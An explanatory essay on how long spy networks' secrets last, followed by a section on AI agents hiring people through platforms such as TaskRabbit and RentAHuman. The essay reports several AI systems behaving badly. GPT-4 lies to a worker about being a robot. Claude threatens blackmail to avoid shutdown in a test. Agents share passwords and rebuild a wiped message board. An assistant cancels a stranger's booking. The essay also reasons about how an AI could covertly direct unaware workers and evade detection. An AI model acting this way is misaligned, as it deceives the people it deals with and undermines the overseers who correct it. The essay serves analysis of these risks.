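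Soviet clerks used a code book to turn words into numbers. They then added random digits from a "one-time pad", a set of pages whose only other copy was with the recipient. Nobody can break the resulting cipher if each page is used only once. But in 1942, with the German army advancing, the Soviet manufacturer produced about 35,000 duplicate pages.

These invented numbers show why that mattered. The clerk adds each column without carrying, so 7 plus 5 gives 2:

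| | First message | Second message | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number from the code book | 2417 | 5092 | 7425 |
| Digits from the pad | 8853 | 8853 | 0000 |
| What an eavesdropper records | 0260 | 3845 | 7425 |

When an eavesdropper subtracts one message from another enciphered with the same pad, the pad cancels out. He still has to work out which two code numbers differ by the result, such as 7425, and what they mean. In December 1946 Meredith Gardner, an army linguist, read enough of the Soviet messages to discover that Moscow had spies in the atomic bomb project.

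The Americans intercepted hundreds of thousands of messages and eventually released about 2,900, according to the CIA. They read 49% of the 1944 messages of the NKVD, the Soviet security service, but only 1.5% of those from 1945. An agent who first appeared in the traffic in 1945 was therefore much safer than an equally careful agent who appeared in 1944.

Code names protected many agents. The historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr count about 349 Americans in the messages who had a covert relationship with Soviet intelligence, and investigators have matched fewer than half to real names. Moscow sometimes changed a person's code name or gave the old one to someone else. Historians have variously identified a source called "19" as the Czechoslovak president in exile, an adviser to President Roosevelt or an American diplomat. Benson explains that the project lasted until 1980 partly because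 the FBI and other agencies still hoped to identify more code names.

A code name doesn't prove that the person it referred to knew about the connection. Benson (1995) warned that some people in the messages were public figures whose loyalty nobody had questioned, and that others might have been helping the FBI.

American secrecy also protected some spies. Hall and Bill Weisband, a linguist who worked alongside the codebreakers, escaped prosecution for espionage because the government wouldn't reveal Venona in court. Moscow knew about it anyway. Weisband had probably told the Soviets in 1945, and Kim Philby, a Soviet agent in MI6, was officially told of it in 1949. Moscow couldn't take back the messages, but it could warn agents in danger. It is hard to establish how much time this gave them, partly because the official accounts of Venona are unreliable, according to Coldspur's *Inkblots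 and Bullet Holes*.

### A defector who knew a storage room

In June 1953 a newspaper boy in Brooklyn dropped a nickel, which split open to reveal a tiny photograph of columns of numbers. For four years the FBI could not read it or find its owner, according to the bureau's *Rudolph Ivanovich Abel (Hollow Nickel Case)*.

In May 1957, Reino Hayhanen, a KGB officer, walked into the American embassy in Paris. Moscow had just ordered him home, and he didn't want to go. He had spent almost five years in the United States using the identity of Eugene Maki, a real man born in Idaho whose parents had taken him to Estonia as a child. Even Hayhanen's wife, whom he had met in Finland, knew him only as Maki.

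FBI experts used what Hayhanen told them about Soviet codes to decipher the message in the nickel. It welcomed Hayhanen to America and told him not to put his address, place of work and other personal details together in one cipher message. Soviet intelligence had evidently become more careful since 1941, because the message contained nothing that could have led the FBI to him.

Hayhanen had worked for two men in New York. He had met the first, "Mikhail", at a subway station and exchanged messages with him through hiding places. He identified Mikhail from a photograph as Mikhail Svirin, a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations who had already gone back to the Soviet Union.

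After nearly three years, Hayhanen still didn't know what name the second man, his superior "Mark", was using or where he lived. Moscow had told him that Mark had worked abroad under a false identity for several years, according to the CIA's *Colonel Rudolf Ivanovich Abel* (1959).

In 1955 Mark had taken Hayhanen to a storage room where he kept photographic supplies, and Hayhanen remembered roughly where it was. FBI agents found a building at 252 Fulton Street in Brooklyn where a photographer called Emil Goldfus had a studio. They watched it for weeks, photographed Goldfus with a hidden camera and showed the picture to Hayhanen, who recognised him as Mark. The authorities arrested Goldfus on 21 June, six weeks after Hayhanen returned to New York.

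One visit to the storage room had undone years of using false names and meeting in parks. Such lapses would have been hard to avoid entirely, because the two men worked and even travelled together. The hiding places were safer but less reliable. In 1957 the FBI opened one in some park steps and found a two-year-old note asking why nobody had come to a meeting. Workmen had filled the hole with cement before anyone collected the note.

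Mark refused to discuss his work. According to Everything Everywhere's *The Hollow Nickel Case*, he gave the name of a dead colleague, Rudolf Abel, but his own name was Fisher. A court sentenced him to 30 years in prison, and in 1962 the United States exchanged him for the captured American pilot Francis Gary Powers.

The FBI's account identifies one American agent, Roy Rhodes, an army sergeant whom the Soviets had recruited in Moscow. His name was on microfilm from Hayhanen's home. The account doesn't name anyone Abel had recruited, although he had been in North America since 1948. Either he had achieved very little or he protected his agents by staying silent.

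### The chance that somebody talks

In all four cases Moscow limited what people knew about each other. Limiting how many people know a secret at all may matter more, and Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a way to estimate how much. If N people know a secret and each has a chance p of revealing it in any year, the chance that it has leaked after t years is

L = 1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N)).

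The part in the inner brackets, 1 − (1 − p)^N, is the chance that at least one of the N people talks in a given year. The rest of the formula extends this chance to t years.

Grimes originally used the same formula for groups that shrink as members die. Within days of publication, a reader posting as nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out that this made the chance of exposure fall in later years, as if a secret that had already leaked could become secret again. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaces the multiplication by t with an integral, which adds up the yearly risk as N changes:

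L = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ (1 − (1 − p)^N(s)) ds).

When N stays constant, the two versions give the same answer. Grimes estimated p from three American scandals. They were the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee experiment, in which officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic science at the FBI. His lowest estimate was about 4 leaks per million people per year and his highest was 245. For 1,000 people and for 20, they give:

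| People who know | p, per million people per year | Leaked within 10 years | Leaked within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.09 | 4.0% | 9.7% |
| 20 | 4.09 | 0.08% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 245 | 89% | 99.6% |
| 20 | 245 | 4.8% | 11.5% |

Only people who know about the deception count towards N. Crypto AG had more than 250 employees in the 1970s. If all of them had known who owned it, the higher estimate would give a 95% chance of a leak within 50 years. If only 20 people had known, it would be 22%. (The 20 is invented, because it's unclear how many people inside the CIA and the BND knew.)

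But people who don't know a secret can still expose it. Crypto's engineers noticed weak algorithms, and the salesman Hans Bühler accused the company on television after his arrest in Iran. If the other 230 people at Crypto were each a tenth as likely to cause a leak as someone who knew, they would add as much risk as 23 informed people, and the 22% would rise to 41%. Keeping staff unaware would still help a great deal, though less than Grimes's formula implies.

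The estimates of p are the weakest part. The highest is 60 times the lowest, and a second critic on the journal's website, mjrobbins, argued that nobody could get a general value from three such different numbers. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. Grimes also deliberately overstated how many people knew. For PRISM he counted all 30,000 NSA staff, which makes p too low. But he used only scandals that came out, which makes p too high. It is hard to say which error is larger.

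The formula also understates how quickly very large groups would be exposed. Even if every member were certain to talk within a year (p = 1), it would give the secret a 37% chance of lasting that year. This flaw barely affects the figures for 20 people.

Grimes also treats each leak as an independent event, an assumption he kept in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. That assumption suits a spy network less well than a single secret, such as who owns a company, which one leak may be enough to expose. Fuchs's confession made Gold's much more likely, and Gold's made Greenglass's arrest more likely, but none of the three could expose Hall. The graph model used earlier for cells and cutouts better represents how exposure spreads from one agent to another.

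Grimes's estimates also leave out discovery by outsiders, which matters most for the cases here. Only Hayhanen's case began with someone deciding to talk. Direction-finding led the Germans to Wenzel, and codebreaking led investigators to Fuchs, who led them to Gold.

### How long each secret lasted

The main cases can be sorted by how the secret came out. The lengths are approximate and run until the deceived party, an opponent or the public had good evidence of the deception:

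| Route of exposure | Case | How long the secret lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest soon after a visible crime | Killing of Kim Jong-nam, 2017 | 2 days until the first woman's arrest |
| Arrest and a seized phone | Leyton warehouse fire, 2024 | 3 weeks |
| Prisoners who escaped | Englandspiel, 1942–43 | 20 months |
| The agent failed to appear | Zhomov and the CIA, 1987–90 | 3 years |
| A request that real partisans couldn't have met | Operation Jungle, 1949 to about 1953 | 4 years |
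| The deceiver announced it | WiN's Fifth Command, to 1952 | More than 4 years |
| Intercepted message | Von Scheliha in Warsaw and then Berlin, 1937–42 | 5 years |
| Defector, possibly a staged one | The Trust, 1921–27 | 5 years |
| Defector | Abel in North America, 1948–57 | 8 years |
| Decrypted messages, then a shared courier | Gold, 1935–50 | 15 years |
| A man who learned the secret without taking an oath | CIA funding of the US National Student Association, early 1950s to 1967 | 15 years |
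| The owners' own records | Crypto AG, 1970–2020 | 50 years |
| Not exposed before Germany's defeat | Double Cross System | The whole war |

Each route to exposure has only one or two cases, and the secrets were of different kinds, so these cases don't show that defectors are slower than escaped prisoners or that phones are the biggest danger. Police start investigating a warehouse fire the same night, whereas nobody was looking for Crypto's owners in 1970. Some dates are also debatable, since Crypto had been under suspicion for decades before anyone could prove who owned it.

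The table includes only networks that have been discovered, so it can't show how long such secrets usually last. Some undiscovered networks may have collapsed within a month, and others may have lasted longer than Crypto.

Venona provides rare evidence of people who were never firmly identified, including at least 175 of those Haynes and Klehr counted. Their code names are known only because a Soviet manufacturer duplicated some one-time pad pages in 1942, which allowed codebreakers to read some of the messages.

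## AI systems that have given tasks to people

Every principal described so far was a group of people. Since 2023, AI systems have also given tasks to people, almost always because someone had given the system a goal and money to spend. The question in each case is whether the worker knew that an AI system had set the task, and on whose behalf.

### The worker who asked if he was helping a robot

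Before OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in March 2023, researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested whether it could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. In one test, the model hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. The worker asked if he was dealing with a robot, and the model replied that it was a person with poor sight. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave a short account of this exchange that became famous. The annotated transcript in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows how much the researchers helped the model.

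The researchers' prompt instructed the model to hire a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs. They also gave it a TaskRabbit login, a debit card with $250 on it and a fake name, Mary Brown. The model had no browser, so a researcher carried out its commands and described the results to it in text.

The model offered $20, and the worker opened the account. When the model tried to log in, it got another CAPTCHA and proposed giving the puzzle to a second copy of itself. A researcher replaced that step with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The worker solved this one, but a second appeared. He then asked his question, with a laughing reaction. The model wrote in its private reasoning that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. The worker may have believed the excuse, and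 he solved the second puzzle. His answer came too late, and the model never logged in.

The worker therefore didn't know that an AI system had hired him or that he was part of a test, and nobody tells him in the transcript. *AI Deception* (2023) stresses that the model had received "no suggestions to lie". *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that the researchers had suggested hiring someone, but agrees that the model chose the lie about its sight. Both are right that the model came up with the excuse, but the researchers had supplied the fake name, so the worker thought he was talking to Mary before the model made anything up.

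The lie may not have mattered much, since the worker had already opened the account and solved one puzzle for a stranger. ARC also found that GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself. The test is now mostly of historical interest, because by 2026 AI agents were advertising jobs and interviewing applicants without a researcher to click the buttons.

### How many of RentAHuman's tasks came from AI systems

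RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents and people advertise paid tasks, including physical ones. The agents connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking AI models to other software, and usually act for a company or a developer. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that more than 776,000 people had signed up to work by July, by the platform's own count.

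It is much harder to find out how many of the tasks came from AI systems. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 listings from February, and YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 from the end of May, all but one of them from RentAHuman:

| Date | Possible sign of an AI system | Listings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
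| 20 February | Came through MCP | 47 of 303 | 15.5% |
| 20 February | Came through another software connection | 52 of 303 | 17.2% |
| 20 February | Poster labelled as something other than "human" | 3 of 303 | 1.0% |
| 31 May | Poster labelled as an agent or bot | 72 of 779 | 9.2% |

The first two rows add up to about a third of the February listings. Mehta and Deshkumar call this a minimum for automated posting, because a program can also operate the ordinary website. The share posted by AI systems could be lower, since a person can write a simple script or approve each post by hand. The May figure relies on labels that users or the platform chose, and the 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names. The two studies measured different things, so they don't show that the share fell from a third to a tenth.

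The labels did not help workers in February, because the platform marked as "human" all 99 listings that had come through software. By contrast, YeckehZaare found that workers were asked to prove their own identity in 31% of the May listings.

Some posters did reveal themselves in their adverts. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes an advert for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to "my human David" at the door of a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. Anyone who took the job would have known that it was for David and that an AI agent had apparently posted it.

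Other listings revealed much less. An account called GroundAssist asked people to phone an organisation, such as a public library, and send the answers to a web address. Workers could see the instructions but not what the answers were for. Some of the listings gave the address 127.0.0.1, which always refers to the computer using it, so workers who used it would have sent the answers to their own computers. Mehta and Deshkumar take the address as a sign of a program running without human review, though a careless programmer could make the same mistake.

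Some AI systems may have tried to hire people without their own users' knowledge. One possible case is an account called "Cursor Agent", which posted seven software and design jobs, apparently from an AI assistant inside a programmer's code editor.

Few of these tasks seem to have led to paid work. Mehta and Deshkumar's figures conflict, but they suggest that workers had filled fewer than 3% of the 12,049 places on offer. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had no places filled. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page for one listing and sent proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. By May, more than half of the listings had been cancelled.

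Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, had a similar experience when he offered himself for $5 an hour. No AI agent contacted him, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents*, so he applied for jobs. An AI agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to the AI company Anthropic on behalf of a start-up. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. Rogers knew he was dealing with an AI agent. He earned nothing in two days. Futurism's *Boss Moves* expressed doubt that the site was working as advertised.

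### Shops with an AI manager

There is much better evidence of people working for AI managers at businesses set up by Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by letting them run real operations. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco gift shop run by an AI agent called Luna, which it gave $100,000 and told to make a profit. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes how Luna handles hiring, stock and prices while the human staff greet customers and fill the shelves.

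Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. It offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. It didn't always tell them that it was an AI. Luna explained that being an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because mentioning it would confuse candidates and probably put off good ones. But it did tell people who asked directly, according to an Andon Labs statement quoted by Good Morning America.

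Intelligence services have hidden their identity from potential recruits for much the same reason. Luna concealed less than the AI in the TaskRabbit test, because it answered honestly when asked if it was an AI. But an applicant who never asked and was turned down after a phone call may still not know they had spoken to one.

This is the closest case in the reporting on the shop to a worker learning only later that the employer was an AI, but the reporting doesn't describe anyone who started work there without knowing. Felix Johnson, whom Luna hired, said he was wary because of AI scams, according to Moneywise, so he at least suspected something. In any case, the AI is only the manager. Andon Labs, a company run by humans, legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay.

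Those humans have also been involved in important decisions. In August the shop dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had lost track of its own attendance policy, and Andon Labs told it to look the policy up and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. Headlines presented this as the first time an AI had fired a human. In Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI*, another employee called his supervisor "a damn near non-entity". A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows that by December Luna was running on a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2.

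Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm, run by an AI agent called Mona. When one of the company's cafés needed a barista, the AI agent in charge advertised the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers, according to Fortune (2026). The baristas in Stockholm know that Mona is their manager. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, and that the baristas set up a "Hall of Shame" shelf for Mona's strangest purchases.

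### A crime divided into legal errands

Joshua Krook, a legal researcher at the University of Antwerp, asks what would happen if an AI agent hired people for a crime without telling them. His paper is a legal analysis of imagined scenarios, and he doesn't report any case of an AI agent doing this.

In his main example, a user gets around an AI agent's safeguards and orders a terrorist attack. The agent hires one person to buy fertiliser and another to buy a backpack. Others rent storage space, find out where a big sporting event will take place and buy tickets for it. Each errand is legal, and nobody who does only one can see the plan.

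English law calls a person who unknowingly carries out someone else's crime an "innocent agent", and treats the person who planned the crime as the one who committed it. In an old case that Krook cites, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. She did not know it was poisoned and gave it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder but not the wife.

Krook argues that this doesn't work when the planner is an AI system, because a court can't convict software. The user might have asked only for something legal, such as making money, and the developer might not have foreseen the crime. If the hired workers didn't know about it either, nobody would be guilty. But a worker who suspected a crime and chose not to ask could still be liable.

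He considers five scenarios, each with four parties: the user, the AI agent, the developer and the hired worker. Of the 20 combinations, he finds clear liability in one, possible liability in ten and none in nine. But five of those nine involve the AI agent, which he had already assumed could not be liable, so the tally makes the liability gap look bigger than it is. The important question is whether any human is liable for a particular crime, and in the terrorism example the user clearly would be.

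The example also leaves out the hardest part of the plan, because none of the five people builds a bomb or takes it anywhere. Somebody would still have to do something that looks much less innocent, or the AI agent would have to deceive a courier as well.

Krook is more convincing about cases where the user is anonymous. The hired workers might then be the only people the police could find, and he warns that the authorities would have a strong incentive to hold them responsible. His proposals include strict liability for workers where the risk is common knowledge, so a court could convict them without proving that they knew about the crime. This might make people more careful about which jobs they accept, but it could also punish some who had been deceived.

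### Whose ends the AI systems served

In most of the confirmed cases, the AI agent works for a user who is open about using it. Andon Labs publicises its shops, and the Pepsi advert named its beneficiary. Such an agent can still hide that it is an AI from the people it hires, as Luna sometimes did.

The evidence is less complete for criminals and states. Mehta and Deshkumar found RentAHuman listings, some posted through software, that sought people to open email or financial accounts in bulk. They think humans were behind the listings, and the software may not have been an AI system. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations. According to Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms*, the hackers posed as a security firm running tests and split the attack into harmless-looking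 pieces. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Here Claude was in the position of the unwitting contractor, and the attack involved no hired workers.

States have used AI systems for covert work, and people have used automated accounts to seek workers for apparent fraud. But none of these cases shows a criminal or a state using an AI system to direct people who didn't know an AI was involved. The recruiters who hire saboteurs on Telegram are human, as far as anyone has established.

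There is no confirmed case of an AI system hiring people for its own ends. The closest is a RentAHuman listing in which an AI agent called "Bubo Dangerson" offered $90 to anyone who would design a robot shell, writing, "I need a body." The listing received 31 applications. The account posted its listings less than two minutes apart, which suggests automation, but the agent's owner may well have told it to ask for a body or to play a character who wanted one.

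AI agents have gone beyond what their users wanted. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports that a man in Australia asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class, and it chose to cancel a stranger's booking. The assistant hired nobody, but an AI agent that can pay people could also exceed its instructions by hiring them.

*Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 paper by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, found that the AI agents studied rarely acted on their own initiative and kept asking their owners for instructions. But by August, OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents in its tests had, without human direction, set up a message board to share passwords and hacking methods. When staff unknowingly wiped the board, the agents found another way to communicate within two days.

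The owner's instructions to "Bubo Dangerson" would probably show whose idea the body was. RentAHuman's public listings don't include such instructions, and YeckehZaare warns that the listings' labels can't show who designed a task or who benefits from it.

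## Where intelligence practice fails as a model for an AI that uses unaware people

Nobody has confirmed a case of an AI system hiring people for its own ends, so judging the risk requires reasoning from other cases. Intelligence history is an obvious source, but an AI system differs from an intelligence service in ways that only sometimes help the AI.

How well intelligence practice works as a model depends a lot on who is behind the AI system. If the GRU replaced its Telegram recruiters with AI agents, it would still have Russia's money and a territory that European police can't enter, so most of the earlier cases would apply fairly directly. The comparison below is with an AI system that has no state behind it, because it works for an anonymous user or has begun to pursue its own goals.

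| In the historical cases | What differs for an AI system | Which way it cuts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services were short of good handlers | It can write patiently to many people at once, in many languages | For the AI system | Interviews and one small experiment |
| Handlers defected or confessed | There is nobody to arrest, but investigators may be able to copy and question the system | Depends on whether they can find it | Published arguments on both sides |
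| States exchanged, sheltered and threatened people | It can threaten people but not shelter them | Against, though less for one-off tasks | Inference |
| Officers met their important agents and watched how they behaved | It can meet people only through other people | Against | Inference, partly from a KGB survey |
| Services could pay in cash and keep their files at home | Payment firms, platforms and model providers keep records | Against | Sabotage cases and inference |
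| Networks shared codes, couriers and recruiters | Copies of one model may also share habits | Against, perhaps weakly | Inference |
| Principals believed false reports | It may have no other way to learn what happened | Against | Fraud cases and trials of AI shopkeepers |

### Attention for many people at once

Masterman thought that one MI5 officer could handle no more than two important double agents. Russia's recruiters on Telegram avoid the shortage of handlers by giving each recruit very little attention. Indrek Kannik, the director of an Estonian security think tank, told OCCRP that this was "trash fishing" because the success rate is so low, but that it costs hardly anything.

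An AI system could in principle give thousands of people the kind of attention that MI5 gave Garbo. The best evidence on whether this would work comes from a study of romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals befriend a stranger by text for weeks and then persuade them to make a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for a week. The volunteers thought both partners were people, but one was an AI system. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI system persuaded 46% of them and the human partner 18%, and the volunteers trusted the AI system more.

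With 22 volunteers, that is roughly ten people against four. The two partners also recommended different apps, which may have affected the result. The human partners had six hours of training, whereas a real scammer may have had months of practice. The volunteers had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, so the experiment can't show how many strangers would have kept replying. The experiment is decent evidence that an AI system can win trust by text within a week, but installing an app is a much smaller commitment than carrying a parcel for someone you have never met.

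One volunteer had asked the AI partner whether it was using AI to write its answers, and believed the explanation. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it, though guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Some volunteers may also have noticed something earlier and decided not to think about it, like the engineer at Crypto who stayed for 16 years.

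They also interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds in Southeast Asia. From late 2024 onwards, they asked 34 of them about AI, and all 34 used ChatGPT every day, for example to translate messages or draft replies. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff did the early chatting, which an AI system could take over. But nobody described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Trafficked workers were still cheaper, and at least until 2025, managers left the most important step, getting the money, to their most experienced people.

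An AI that can write to many people may also fail to keep track of them. MI5 needed 35 volumes of files to keep Snow's story consistent, while Luna, the AI shop manager in San Francisco, lost track of its own attendance policy. Newer models will presumably do better.

### Nobody to arrest, but something to question

Hayhanen defected because he didn't want to go home, and he led the FBI to Abel. An AI system wouldn't defect for that reason, and police can't offer it a shorter sentence for cooperating. It might also be less likely to refuse dishonest work. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that machines are often more likely than humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Someone who used AI systems as handlers and cutouts could therefore share the secret with fewer people, which leaves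 fewer who might come to object on moral grounds.

But an AI system can be easier to investigate than a person once someone controls it. In *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (2026), Melissa Graves, who teaches intelligence studies, argues that investigators can pause an AI system, copy it and question the copies in ways that are impossible with a human officer. They can also translate part of its internal activity into words. In one case she describes, the translation showed that a model that had cheated on a training task was considering how to avoid detection.

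Help Net Security, summarising Krook, makes the opposite point that someone can clone an AI agent, or restart it under a new account or with another provider, faster than the authorities can act. The two arguments apply at different stages. Graves is writing about systems that an intelligence agency runs and can inspect at any time, whereas police who have only a username have nothing to inspect. If they find the system, its logs might contain every message it sent to every worker, while Abel told the FBI nothing about his work.

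Graves also recalls how the FBI caught two of the most damaging American spies. Robert Hanssen, an FBI officer, spied for Moscow on and off for over two decades until a Russian source supplied evidence that identified him. Investigators found Aldrich Ames partly through his finances. An AI system's finances may be just as revealing, but it is less clear who would inform on it as the Russian source informed on Hanssen. The informant might be the system's user or an employee of the company whose computers it runs on.

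The worker could ask whether they are dealing with an AI, and Luna admitted to being one when applicants asked directly. But Gressel and colleagues asked three models that they had instructed to pose as a human, 300 times in total, and never got a truthful answer. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently, but a worker cannot know which model is writing or what instructions it has.

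### What a state can do for its agents

The United States released Abel to get its captured pilot back, and the BND paid $1 million to free Hans Bühler from Iran. Russia can also help people before they start working for it. ICCT describes several cases in which criminals convicted or wanted in Russia suddenly disappeared from its wanted lists and turned up in Europe as saboteurs. An AI system can't drop charges or let a fugitive across a border.

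Disposable agents might not miss this protection, because few of them get any. The teenager who burned an IKEA store in Vilnius received a used vehicle but not the €10,000 his recruiters had promised, according to RUSI. The method continues because the recruiters are safe. London detectives couldn't arrest whoever was behind "Privet Bot". But an AI system runs on computers that somebody owns, and if police can identify the owner, a court can usually order them to hand over the records or switch the system off.

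Blackmail is one hold over people that doesn't require a state. The KGB used it to keep Baumgarten, who had incriminated himself while believing he was spying for West Germany. In a 2025 experiment that Graves describes, Anthropic's model Claude controlled a fictional company's email and discovered that the executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The researchers had designed the situation to test for blackmail, and most of the 16 models they tested showed some tendency towards it. By May 2026 Anthropic reported a blackmail rate near zero for one newer model.

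### Vetting someone you can't meet

The KGB's 1988 survey of North Africa, which The Interpreter summarised, advised officers to meet most agents as little as possible. But officers had to meet recruiter agents in person to train them, watch their behaviour and keep them loyal. The survey also warned that an agent who had learned the KGB's tests would recognise them when he was tested himself.

Even Russia's online recruitment relies partly on people who already know each other. ICCT found that friends were crucial in recruiting the youngest saboteurs. Refugees from Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine often heard from a prewar acquaintance who had stayed behind and now worked for the GRU. An AI system has no old acquaintances to recruit through. It could pay someone to vet a recruit, but it would have to trust that person too, and that trust could be misplaced, as it was when the Islamic State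 planner al-Sudani relied on a contact who was an FBI informant.

Loyalty may be less of a problem. Ornella Gilligmann fell in love with a fighter who didn't exist, and one of Gressel's volunteers said afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." But people may lose their affection for an invented person when they learn the truth. Margarete Breitbach's lover was real, and she still gave the Stasi only minor information after he left.

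### Records and repeated habits

Any principal that pays strangers online leaves traces with companies it doesn't control. RUSI describes three saboteurs who each received about $1,000 in cryptocurrency from the same broker's wallet, in a case that a blockchain analyst attributed to the GRU. Analysts traced the money back to one source and could link the three men, even though the men may not have known of each other.

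Usually, though, the authorities identify a handler's wallet only after they have arrested somebody. An AI system that splits a job into harmless errands might leave another record, because the model provider may hold the instructions for all of them and could see the plan, even though each worker sees only one errand. Anthropic detected the Chinese hackers who had divided their attack in this way and were sending requests faster than any human team could. The provider can't see the plan if someone runs an openly available model on private computers, which is one of the situations Krook worries about.

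One exposed case can also reveal others. After the police caught the British group that Wagner's accounts had recruited, European agencies gradually mapped a wider network of Wagner's disposable agents, according to European Pravda's *Media* (2026). A network run by copies of one AI model might be easier to map, since the copies could tend to use the same cover stories, pay in similar ways and make the same mistakes. No study has tested this for hired workers. A model can write in many styles, and millions of innocent people use the same models, so a familiar turn of phrase may identify the model but not the network.

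Two unrelated features shared by a group of tasks can be strong evidence of a common source, even when each feature is weak evidence alone. Suppose a website carries 10,000 tasks from AI agents, and ten of them belong to one hidden network. All ten contain an odd phrase that also appears in 1% of the innocent tasks. A search for the phrase finds about 110 tasks, of which only 9% belong to the network. If all ten also share a payment pattern that appears in 1% of innocent tasks, and the two features are unrelated, a search for both finds about 11 tasks, ten of which belong to the network.

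### Reports the principal can't check

SOE supplied a network that didn't exist because it believed the radio messages it received. People who work for online platforms also invent reports, for ordinary reasons. In 2025 a former driver for the food-delivery company DoorDash admitted his part in a fraud that cost the company over $2.5 million in payments for deliveries nobody made, according to Fortune's *A DoorDash driver says he helped steal more than $2.5 million* (2025).

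Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* explains that RentAHuman releases the money for a task after the worker sends a photograph. Photographs are getting less reliable as proof. Small (2026) reported in *A DoorDash Driver Was Fired for Using AI to Fake Food Delivery* that a driver sent a customer in Texas an AI-generated picture of his food at the front door. The customer could see that it wasn't his door, but an AI system that had never seen the door might have paid.

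AI shopkeepers have also been easy to manipulate. In 2025 Anthropic employees goaded an AI shopkeeper in their office into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, according to the company's *Project Vend* (2025). The OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) puts the losses across Anthropic's vending machine trials at over $1,000. The employees were only having fun, but an undercover police officer could do the same thing more carefully by accepting a task, reporting success and waiting to see what the system asked for next. This would be a form of playback that needs no captured radio or cooperative prisoner.

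A principal can pay a second person to check on the first, as the GRU did in Lithuania. An AI system could also rely on public information, such as news reports of a fire at a warehouse it wanted burned. For a quieter task, such as leaving a package somewhere, it might never find out whether the person had done it.

### Decades of success, or failure without a state

Crypto AG's unaware staff served a hidden principal for about 50 years, but its chief executives knew the secret, two governments paid to protect it, and the staff were making and selling real machines. None of the networks that asked unaware people to do something odd or illegal lasted nearly as long. An AI system could copy Crypto AG only by owning a working business, and a business usually needs people to sign for it. Someone would probably have to know the secret, or at least sign papers without asking why. Fortune notes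 that even the two full-time workers whom Luna hired are formally employees of Andon Labs.

The record can't really support the opposite reading either, that such networks fail without a state behind them, because nearly every principal in it was a state. These cases show that states ran long deceptions, but not whether anyone else could.

The cases that don't involve a state had mixed results. Juan Pujol deceived German intelligence for nine months before Britain employed him, but his agents were imaginary, so he had no workers to manage. Ines Madani deceived one woman for about three months, and their car bomb failed to ignite. Romance-baiting gangs have been far more successful. Gressel and colleagues identified over 500 suspected sites in four countries and report that fewer than 0.05% of those responsible are ever caught. But the people these gangs deceive are victims who hand over money,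 while most of the workers know it is a fraud. The managers also arrange protection from local authorities, which is some of what a state would give them.

The disposable-agent cases, in which anonymous recruiters work by text and pay little, only partly settle whether an AI system could use people as a state does. They suggest that getting strangers to do single tasks doesn't require a state. A recruit who doesn't know that Russia is behind a Telegram account can't be relying on Russia to protect him. If he takes the job anyway, he would presumably take it from an AI system that offered the same money. In one count, more than half of the recruits did know whom they were working for, so this reasoning applies only to the rest.

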